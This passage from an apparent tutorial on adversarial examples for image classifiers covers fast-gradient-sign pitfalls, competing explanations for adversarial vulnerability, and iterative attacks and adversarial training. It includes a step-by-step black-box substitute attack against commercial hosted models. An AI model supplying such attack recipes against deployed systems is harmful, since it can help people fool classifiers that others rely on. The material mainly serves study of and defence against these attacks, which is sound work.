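A limit of 0.25 allows each pixel to change by about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, which in a photograph is enough to hide the fine differences in shade that make up fur or skin. An MNIST digit is almost entirely black and white, and each pixel records whether there is ink at that point. After a change of 0.25, black pixels are at most 0.25 and white pixels at least 0.75, so a reader can still tell them apart. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to justify the limit, and noted that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The perturbations are still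 about four times as large per pixel as those L-BFGS found on MNIST, so the high error rates don't show that the one-step method is as good as L-BFGS at finding small changes.

The CIFAR-10 limit of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation of the pixel values, not a fraction of the brightness range. The team had preprocessed the images so that these values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

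Their best-known picture is a photograph of a panda, which they altered with ε = 0.007 to fool an ImageNet network called GoogLeNet. The network labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the image. Kurakin and colleagues measured how often the attack works on photographs, using Inception v3, a later ImageNet network that misclassified about 22% of unaltered photographs. Under the attack, its error was between 63% and 69% for ε from 2/255 to 32/255, so it still classified about a third of the photographs correctly, even at the larger values.

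### What goes wrong in practice

The method remains popular because it takes little computation and is easy to program. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes it as the most widely used adversarial test in the literature. PyTorch, a machine learning library, has a tutorial that uses it against an MNIST classifier. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) recommends it as a baseline for teaching and benchmarks, with a multi-step attack as the stronger reference. Even as a baseline, it can give misleading results if the attacker makes one of several mistakes.

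People often make mistakes by confusing pixel scales. Kurakin and colleagues give ε on a scale from 0 to 255, so their limit of 8 means 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using 8 on the 0 to 1 scale destroys the picture. If an attacker instead uses 0.031 on the 0 to 255 scale, the picture barely changes, and the attacker may conclude that a fragile network is robust. The panda example's ε of 0.007 is in GoogLeNet's own units and equals one brightness step, or about 0.004 on the 0 to 1 scale.

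Many networks also divide input pixel values by their standard deviation. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation was about 0.2, so a step of 0.031 in the network's units would change the real pixels by only 0.006. Changing the real pixels by 0.031 would require a step of 0.157.

The formula also ignores the box constraint, so with ε = 0.25 a black pixel with a negative sign would go from 0 to −0.25. The attacker has to clip such values back to the valid range, or the success rate will include inputs that aren't valid images. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes clipping as an optional setting in cleverhans, a library of attacks. The same problem arises with other kinds of data. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) describes taking the step in normalised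 units and then moving the result back to plausible values in the original units.

Saving the picture can also undo the attack. If the file format rounds each pixel to the nearest of 256 levels, any change smaller than half a level disappears. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) states that the panda perturbation is too small to survive in an ordinary 8-bit PNG file, although Goodfellow and colleagues give its size as one full level.

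The attack can fail because the computed gradient is zero. Multiplying the four-input classifier's weights and constant by 100 changes no input's class, so the attack should still need only ε = 0.067. But the score of x is now 40, and the probability of A is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient of the loss and its sign are then zero, so the attack returns the original input. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) credits Carlini and Wagner with identifying vanishing cross-entropy gradients as a possible cause of failed attacks. Here the attacker can avoid the problem by using the gradient of the score instead of the loss.

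A small but nonzero gradient doesn't weaken the attack, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. The formula printed in the cleverhans report omits the sign function and loses this advantage. On the original four-input classifier with ε = 0.07, the printed version lowers the score only to 0.12, and the class stays A.

A very large ε produces errors that mean little. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with limits from 2/255 to 128/255. Inception v3's accuracy halved at the smallest limit, stayed about the same up to 32/255, and fell almost to zero at 128/255, where people couldn't recognise the pictures either. The researchers used limits of 16/255 or less in the rest of their experiments. Once ε reaches 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, from which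 no classifier could recover the original label.

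## Why do adversarial examples exist, and why do they fool more than one network?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why adversarial examples exist and why they transfer between networks, and haven't settled on one.

### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Engineers favour units that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. These include maxout units and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. If a network is nearly linear around an image, any perturbation that points even roughly the same way as the input gradient raises the loss, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions. Early explanations had instead blamed the non-linearity of deep networks, and Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets.

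To check this, the team took a picture of a 4, moved it in the direction of the sign step, and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network against ε. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the network's wrong predictions stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets, at least for that picture. It is weaker evidence for the linear explanation, because a maxout network is piecewise linear and produces straight segments along any line. The linear explanation requires the slope to stay about the same over the length of an attack.

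Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, a less linear model whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored centre. At ε = 0.25 it misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% when wrong. The maxout network was wrong more often and far more confident in its errors. This fits the linear explanation, but RBF networks generalise poorly. The team also tried deeper models of a similar kind, but every one non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high error on its training data.

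Two further experiments tested rival ideas. The first idea was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, which averaging many networks should cancel out. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of digits altered to fool only one member. The twelve networks had learned from the same digits and differed only in their random choices during training, so the experiment ruled out quirks from those choices but not from the data. The second idea was that a model might resist attack if it learned what digits look like as well as how to label them. A model of this type misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of altered ones.

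Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Their algorithm takes a line between two images and finds every point where a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to the next. They applied it to the line from an image to its fast gradient sign example, and to a line of the same length in a random direction. The attack line crossed many pieces, usually more than the random line did, whereas it would have stayed on one piece if the linear explanation held exactly. In one comparison, on a normally trained network, the attack line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as the random line, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

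The gradients along the attack line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average, so the many pieces the line crosses don't have the similar slopes that the explanation needs. The proofs for random networks in the previous section require a gradient that barely changes during the step, so they can't explain why the attack works on networks like these.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that a path of the same length crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained to resist attacks. The robust networks were therefore more linear near the data, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that linearity causes adversarial examples. The slope matters too, since a linear score with small weights is robust. Near-linearity makes an attack easy to compute, but it doesn't determine how small ε can be for the attack to succeed.

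### A boundary that lies too close to the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already objected that many inputs and a linear model are not enough to produce adversarial examples. As an image gains pixels, the effect of a perturbation on the score grows, but so does the score of the unperturbed image. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes, to tell 3s from 7s. They then enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side and trained another. Fooling each classifier on 99% of the digits took an L2 distance of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

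This seems to contradict the experiment with enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, where networks became more fragile. The difference probably comes from how training scales the weights. If each pixel is replaced by several copies, a linear classifier can divide the old weight among them, which changes neither the score nor the effect of a sign step. A penalty on large weights favours this solution. In the deep networks, the weights did not shrink enough to cancel out the extra pixels.

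Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. In each 100 by 100 pixel image, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on these images gives the noise no weight and every pixel on the right equal weight. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

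"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" starts from the fact that natural images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate the classes well within that part and still pass very close to it. Suppose that each input has two values. The first is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the second is always 0. The score x₁ + kx₂ classifies every input correctly for any k, but the distance from an input to the boundary is 1/√(1 + k²). With k = 0 the distance is 1, and with k = 10 it is about 0.1. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data don't vary has left accuracy unchanged but made the smallest adversarial perturbation about ten times smaller.

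The same happens if the data vary a little in that direction. Tanay and Griffin calculated an example in which the data spread a thousandth as far along the second direction as along the first. In that example, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2% of inputs.

Overfitting can produce such a tilt. With 5% of the half-black and half-white images replaced by pure noise, a classifier trained with a suitable weight penalty tilted by only 3 degrees. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every noise image and tilted by 87 degrees, and the perturbations that fooled it were faint and looked random, like those that fool deep networks. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees, and the test error was lowest at a tilt between these two.

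They suggested that deep networks overfit in a similar way, but their experiments covered only linear classifiers. One experiment also weakens the link to overfitting, because after they rescaled each pixel by its variation, the best classifier had a test error of only 1.2% but was still tilted by about 86 degrees. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. In its experiments, training against stronger attacks kept adversarial examples closer to the region of natural images.

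### Patterns that predict well but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial perturbations carry useful information about new images, which they would not if they exploited only overfitting. They attribute this to real patterns in photographs that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose that one pixel is always 0.51 in pictures of cats and 0.49 in pictures of dogs. The pixel identifies the animal perfectly, but an attacker who can change it by 0.02 can make a cat look like a dog to any classifier that relies on it.

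For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted δ for every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

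To test whether networks use non-robust features, the team made a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took each picture in the CIFAR-10 training set, such as a dog, and chose another class, such as cat. They then found a small perturbation that made a standard network classify the picture as a cat, and labelled the altered picture "cat". They trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

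| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strictest test. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will misclassify real dogs as cats. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the perturbations, which contain patterns that also occur in real cats.

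The team also ran the experiment in the other direction. They started from randomly chosen pictures and adjusted them until an adversarially trained network responded to each as it did to a particular training picture. This kept the features that the robust network used and made the others useless. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures was accurate and fairly robust, although its training included no adversarial examples.

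The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In *A Discussion of 'Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features'*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that do not rely on non-robust features, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and that fragility can have other causes. In another reply, Gabriel Goh showed that a little of the accuracy with random labels comes from robust features that the perturbations also alter. This doesn't affect the results in the last row, where robust features point to the wrong class.

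*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are useful in general. It points out that Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained to predict labels, so they may not be real features of the images.

### Features that share neurons

Work from 2025 and 2026 looks for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. A layer with 500 neurons can represent thousands of features through superposition, which assigns each feature a direction in the 500-dimensional space of neuron activity instead of its own neuron. At most 500 directions can be at right angles to one another, so many of the features overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. Ordinary images contain few features, so the overlap does little harm, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each by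 0.05 raises "cat" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features are in the data, the more of them such a network represents. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped at one particular arrangement of features. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and features overlapped about twice as much in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

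They then studied ResNet18, an ImageNet network, where nobody can measure superposition directly. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. A multi-step attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but the single sign step raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could test whether adversarial training affects superposition but not whether superposition affects robustness.

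Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which the right answer is known after any perturbation. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network compresses the input x into a short vector Ex and computes the logit of class c as d_c·Ex, where E is a matrix and d_c is a vector for that class. To move the answer from class j to class k, the attacker has to raise

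Z_k − Z_j = (d_k − d_j)·Ex.

The best perturbation of a given length points along Eᵀ(d_k − d_j), by the same argument as for the L2 step. In the trained networks, this perturbation changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to d_i·(d_k − d_j). If the class vectors are all at right angles to each other, this change is zero for every class other than j and k, so the attacker can only add real evidence for k and remove real evidence for j. If the vectors overlap, changing the evidence for unrelated classes also helps the attacker.

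A multi-step attack found perturbations in nearly the same direction as this formula gives, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This match is expected because the network is linear. A stronger result came from networks with as many dimensions as classes, where the vectors can all be at right angles. In 1,000 attempts on these networks, no attack changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. These networks are also linear, so the result agrees with Tanay and Griffin that linearity alone does not produce adversarial examples.

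The evidence from image classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and forced the ten classes through a two-dimensional layer. The overlaps between class vectors predicted how an attack would affect the logits of the other eight classes, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.16 for a ten-dimensional layer. The two-dimensional layer also reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. Strong penalties on large weights raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 without a narrow layer, because they made the network use fewer dimensions. The team concludes that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. When a network has enough dimensions for all its classes, overlap in the last layer seems to explain little, though features may also overlap in earlier layers.

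### What does each account predict about transfer?

The linear explanation predicts that networks trained on the same task all learn roughly the weights of a linear classifier, and so make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a maxout network, then gave them to a softmax classifier with no hidden layers and to the RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they predicted the same class 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network and the maxout network were both wrong, they predicted the same class 54.3% of the time.

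If mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, two unrelated classifiers would agree 11% of the time. But classifiers tend to mistake altered digits for only a few others, and if most mistakes fell into two classes, unrelated classifiers could agree about half the time. The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% is therefore better evidence than either figure alone, and it supports the prediction.

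Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared more types of model. They split 50,000 MNIST digits into five separate sets and trained a model of each type on each set. With ε = 0.3, more than 94% of the examples made for one logistic regression model, a linear classifier, also fooled another. For deep networks, the figure was at least 49%. The linear explanation predicts the strong transfer between linear models.

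Adversarial examples transfer less reliably between different types of model. With ε = 0.25, a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression. A deep network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%, depending on the type of model the examples were made for. Deep networks therefore share only some of a linear classifier's weaknesses. The lowest figures may also reflect weaker attacks, because the perturbations made for decision trees were about a tenth as large as the others.

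Boundary tilting does not explain why two networks would tilt in the same direction. If each network tilts to fit chance patterns in its own training set, examples should rarely transfer between networks trained on separate data. They often do transfer, both in these experiments and in Szegedy and colleagues' first tests with amplified perturbations. Tilting could still explain transfer if the data make certain directions more likely, but that would bring it much closer to the account based on non-robust features. In *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021) argue that as training data grow, a network's worst error shrinks more slowly than its chance of making an error, which leaves small regions where it is wrong. They acknowledge that this does not explain transfer between networks of different designs either.

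If networks rely on non-robust features, adversarial examples should transfer between networks that have learned the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures they had made with a ResNet-50 network. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those pictures. Five designs are a small sample, but Nakkiran's result supports the same prediction, since the examples from which a new network learned nothing also failed to transfer.

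An earlier result also fits this explanation. Adversarial training should make a network stop using non-robust features, so its adversarial examples should transfer less well to ordinary networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made for an adversarially trained maxout network fooled an ordinary one 40.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for examples made for the ordinary network itself.

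Superposition gives a more exact prediction of when attacks transfer. The best perturbation depends only on the dot products between class vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves these unchanged. Two networks whose vectors differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best perturbations, even if all their weights are different. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which classes tended to have evidence in the same input. When the evidence for each class was independent, networks with different random starts arranged their vectors differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. Linking them all in a ring made the arrangements nearly identical, and 98% transferred.

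The prediction held in the synthetic task. In the image classifiers, the team measured only how similar the overlaps were between networks, and on CIFAR-10 the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.99. This is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account, because in both accounts transfer arises when similar data lead networks to similar features.

### Attacking a model through a substitute

Earlier attackers who relied on transfer from a substitute model needed labelled data of their own to train it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got the labels from the target itself. Their attacker can submit images and see only the predicted class, and proceeds as follows:

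1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them, and train a substitute network on the answers.
3. For each image x with label c, create a new image x + λ·sign(∇ₓF_c(x)), where F_c is the substitute's output for class c and λ is a step size such as 0.1.
4. Add the new images to the set, which doubles it, and return to step 2.
5. After about six rounds, attack the substitute with the fast gradient sign method and send the results to the target.

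Step 3 is a search for images where the substitute's output changes quickly, since these are the most informative about where the target's boundaries lie. Substitutes trained on random noise queries failed to learn.

The team tried the attack on commercial services that train a model on a customer's data and keep its weights secret. They uploaded MNIST to MetaMind, which trained a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They also attacked their own traffic-sign network and models hosted by Amazon and Google.

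| Target | Substitute | Adversarial examples that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, digits | Deep network, starting from 150 MNIST test digits | 84.24% |
| MetaMind, digits | Deep network, starting from 100 digits drawn on a trackpad | 78.72% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 96.19% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 88.94% |
| Traffic signs | Three deep networks | 64.24% to 69.03% |

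The substitutes did not need to be accurate classifiers. The two used against MetaMind labelled only 81.20% and 67.00% of ordinary test digits correctly. The least accurate traffic-sign substitute produced examples that transferred at least as well as those from the others. The substitute's design also mattered little, although removing its convolutional layers, which detect small local patterns, reduced transfer the most.

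Doubling the set in every round soon requires thousands of queries, since 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker can avoid this by creating new images from only a fixed number of randomly chosen ones in the later rounds. In their comparison of model types, Papernot and colleagues report that with this change, the attacks on Amazon and Google needed only 800 queries each.

These success rates depend on large perturbations. The MetaMind and traffic-sign attacks used ε = 0.3, about 77/255, which is far above the 8/255 common for photographs. When the team attacked a digit classifier it had trained locally, 85.22% of the examples transferred at ε = 0.5 but only 22.35% at ε = 0.25.

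## What do many small steps gain over one large step?

Because a single sign step can go too far, Kurakin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method is a fixed-budget attack under L-infinity distance, and it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image x.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current image.
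3. Raise or lower every pixel value by a small step α, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip the result. Any value that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to that limit, and any value outside the valid range goes back to the nearest valid value.
5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

Each round computes

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y))), with x₀ = x.

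The team set α to one brightness level out of 255. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε also in brightness levels, which gives 20 steps at ε = 16. A pixel needs 16 steps to reach its limit, so the other four allow for two steps in the wrong direction and two to reverse them. This rule of thumb kept the computation manageable.

Since untargeted attacks on ImageNet often only swap one breed of dog for another, the team added a targeted version, the iterative least-likely-class method. The attacker takes the class t to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original image, and lowers the loss for that class:

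xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, t))).

With a good classifier, t usually has little in common with the correct class, so a dog may become an aeroplane.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose that an attacker can change two inputs by u and v, each between −1 and 1, and that the correct class leads the wrong one by

g(u, v) = 1 − u − 0.2v + 0.8uv.

The attacker starts at (0, 0), where g = 1, and must bring g below zero. The derivative of g is −1 + 0.8v with respect to u and −0.2 + 0.8u with respect to v. Both are negative at the start, so the sign step raises both inputs. One full step leads to (1, 1), where the linear estimate of g is −0.2 but the true value is 0.6, so the attack fails. The estimate omits the term 0.8uv, because of which raising v increases g once u exceeds 0.25.

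Steps of 0.5 let the attacker notice this in time:

| Step | (u, v) | g | Derivatives | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 1.0 | −1.0, −0.2 | Raise both |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | −0.6, 0.2 | Raise u, lower v |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0 | −1.0, 0.6 | Lower v (clipping holds u at 1) |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | −0.3 | −1.4, 0.6 | Lower v |

The third step succeeds, and a fourth would reach (1, −1), where g takes its lowest possible value, −0.6. The one-step attack fails at every step length, because g never falls below 0.55 along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

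Smaller steps follow the gradient more closely, but the attacker needs more of them. With steps of 0.1, g has fallen only to 0.71 after three steps and first drops below zero on the ninth.

### Results on ImageNet

In Kurakin and colleagues' test on the 50,000 validation photographs, the basic iterative method did better than the single step at limits below 48/255, but larger limits brought it no further gain. The least-likely-class method fooled the network on most photographs even at small limits. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues give exact accuracies for Inception v3, which classified about 78% of the unaltered photographs correctly:

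| Attack | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Repeated steps made the targeted attack much stronger. At 8/255, accuracy was 27.2% after one step towards the least likely class and 1.8% after ten. The basic iterative method did little better than a single step, and at 16/255 the network still classified about a quarter of the photographs correctly. The targeted attack left only 0.7% classified correctly at that limit, so nearly all of the remaining quarter must have had adversarial examples that the basic iterative method failed to find.

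### Printing and photographing adversarial examples

In earlier attacks on deep networks, researchers had fed altered image files directly into the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples still fool a classifier when photographed. They printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and used software to crop each picture for Inception v3. They took the photos in ordinary indoor light and held the phone by hand, so the angle and distance varied a little.

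They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial examples that the network classifies correctly after they are photographed. Each test used 102 images. In the average case, they chose the images at random. In the prefiltered case, they kept only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it, with a probability of at least 0.8 for its answer.

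| Attack | Average case, 16/255 | Prefiltered, 16/255 | Prefiltered, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 12.5% | 5.1% | 32.4% |
| Basic iterative | 40.4% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 72.2% | 87.5% | 91.9% |

The one-step attack was the weakest of the three on digital files, but its examples survived printing and photographing best. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, photographing undid 5.1% of the prefiltered one-step examples and 87.5% of the least-likely-class examples. Each test used 102 images, so 5.1% is only about five pictures, but the three attacks ranked in the same order with and without prefiltering and at every limit.

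The team's explanation is that iterated attacks find subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. A one-step attack changes almost every pixel by the full ε, while an iterated attack may change many pixels by less. Each small step also depends on the exact values of all the other pixels at that moment. In the two-input example, suppose the camera's blur replaces u and v with their average. The successful perturbation (1, −0.5) then becomes (0.25, 0.25), where g is 0.75, and the classifier is right again. The blur would not alter a perturbation that changes both inputs equally.

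The results of prefiltering support this explanation. The most confident mistakes survived best with the one-step attack, but with both iterated attacks, prefiltering for confident mistakes raised the destruction rate at 16/255. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the iterated attacks often reach high confidence through fine adjustments between pixels that a photograph does not preserve. In a separate test on 1,000 images, changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative examples, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterated ones.

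The network also misclassifies some photographs of unaltered pictures, so the destruction rate alone does not measure how many errors the attack adds. In the average case at 16/255, the network misclassified 63.6% of the photographed one-step examples and 20.2% of the matching photographs of unaltered pictures. For the least-likely-class attack, the figures were 40.0% and 28.9%. None of the attacks took the camera into account, and the team expected an attack designed to survive being photographed to do better.

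Iterated examples also transferred less well between networks. At 16/255, Kurakin and colleagues took the examples that fooled one Inception v3 network and tested them on another with a different random start. The second network misclassified 56% of the one-step examples, 46% of the basic iterative ones and 13% of the least-likely-class ones. The researchers suggest that repeated steps overfit to the weights of the attacked network. But when every example was included, even those that failed on the first network, the second network's error was about the same for the one-step attack (52%) and the basic iterative one (51%).

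### Random starts and restarts

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) turned the iterated attack into projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard fixed-budget method. "Projected" means that after each step the attacker moves the image to the nearest permitted point. Under L-infinity distance, this is the same clipping as in the basic iterative method, while under L2 distance the attacker shortens any perturbation whose length exceeds the budget.

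Unlike the basic iterative method, PGD starts from a random point within ε of the image. This helps when the gradient at the image is useless. If the lead of the correct class were h(u) = 1 − 2u², its slope at u = 0 would be zero and an attack starting there would never move. From any other starting point, the sign steps lead to u = 1 or u = −1, where h is −1. The attacker can also run PGD from many random points and needs only one run to succeed. If one starting point in ten leads to an adversarial example, twenty independent starts have an 88% chance of finding one.

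A deep network's loss has many local maxima, points from which every small step lowers the loss, and PGD might stop at one much lower than others. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at distinct points, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another, but the final losses for each image were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima, though they acknowledged that isolated ones could still exist, since random starts would probably miss them.

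### Training on one-step examples

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples generated against it. The low cost of the fast gradient sign method first made this practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with the loss

½J(x, y) + ½J(x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y),

and generated new adversarial examples as the weights changed. At ε = 0.25, the network's error on one-step examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When it did misclassify one, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

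The direction of the perturbation was essential. The team also trained networks on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, and these networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of one-step examples. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely give the network a difficult image to train on.

The effect of adversarial training on the weights is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where the worst perturbation reduces the lead of the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the four-input classifier from the first section, that sum is 6. With ε = 0.05, the lead falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the loss rises from 0.513 to 0.644. Adversarial training minimizes the loss under this perturbation, so it favors small weights unless larger ones lower that loss despite increasing the perturbation's effect.

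Kurakin and colleagues applied one-step training to Inception v3 on ImageNet. They replaced half of the images in each training batch with adversarial versions aimed at the least likely class, and varied ε from image to image because a network trained with one fixed value became robust only to that value. The table gives the accuracies at 16/255:

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
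|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Training on one-step adversarial examples nearly eliminated the harm from one-step attacks but gave almost no protection against iterated ones. The team also tried training on iterated examples but saw no benefit, and suspected that this approach needed much larger networks.

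Some one-step results looked even better, but they were misleading. When Kurakin and colleagues both trained and tested a network with the fast gradient sign method, it classified attacked photographs more accurately (87.0%) than ordinary ones (76.6%). They traced this to label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the correct class. Against the four-input classifier, for example, the method adds ε·(−1, 1, −1, 1) to every input of class A and the opposite pattern to every input of class B. A more flexible classifier could learn to identify the class from these patterns.

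Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, for example when it aimed at the least likely class. It also disappeared with iterated attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues also found a little leaking in Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network. It affected at most 79 of the 10,000 test digits, far too few to explain the fall in error from 89.4% to 17.9%.

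### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues described attack and defence as two halves of one problem. If θ stands for the network's weights, the goal is to

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ; x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the perturbation within ε that raises each image's loss the most, and the defender solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep the average of these maximum losses low. If an image's maximum loss is low enough, no perturbation within ε can make the network misclassify it. PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so a low loss under PGD is evidence of robustness but not proof.

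In each round of training, the defender runs PGD against the current network, holds the resulting images fixed, and takes an ordinary training step on them. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation. Networks with ReLUs are not smooth and PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

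The size of the network turned out to matter, as Kurakin and colleagues had suspected. Small MNIST networks trained against PGD learned to give every digit the same label, although they could learn to classify ordinary digits well. The boundary has to go around a whole box of permitted images for each training image, which takes a more complicated function. For their main CIFAR-10 result, Mądry and colleagues used a network with layers ten times as wide as usual and trained it on seven-step PGD examples. Their accuracies in 2017 were as follows:

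| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Shorter PGD (40 steps on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
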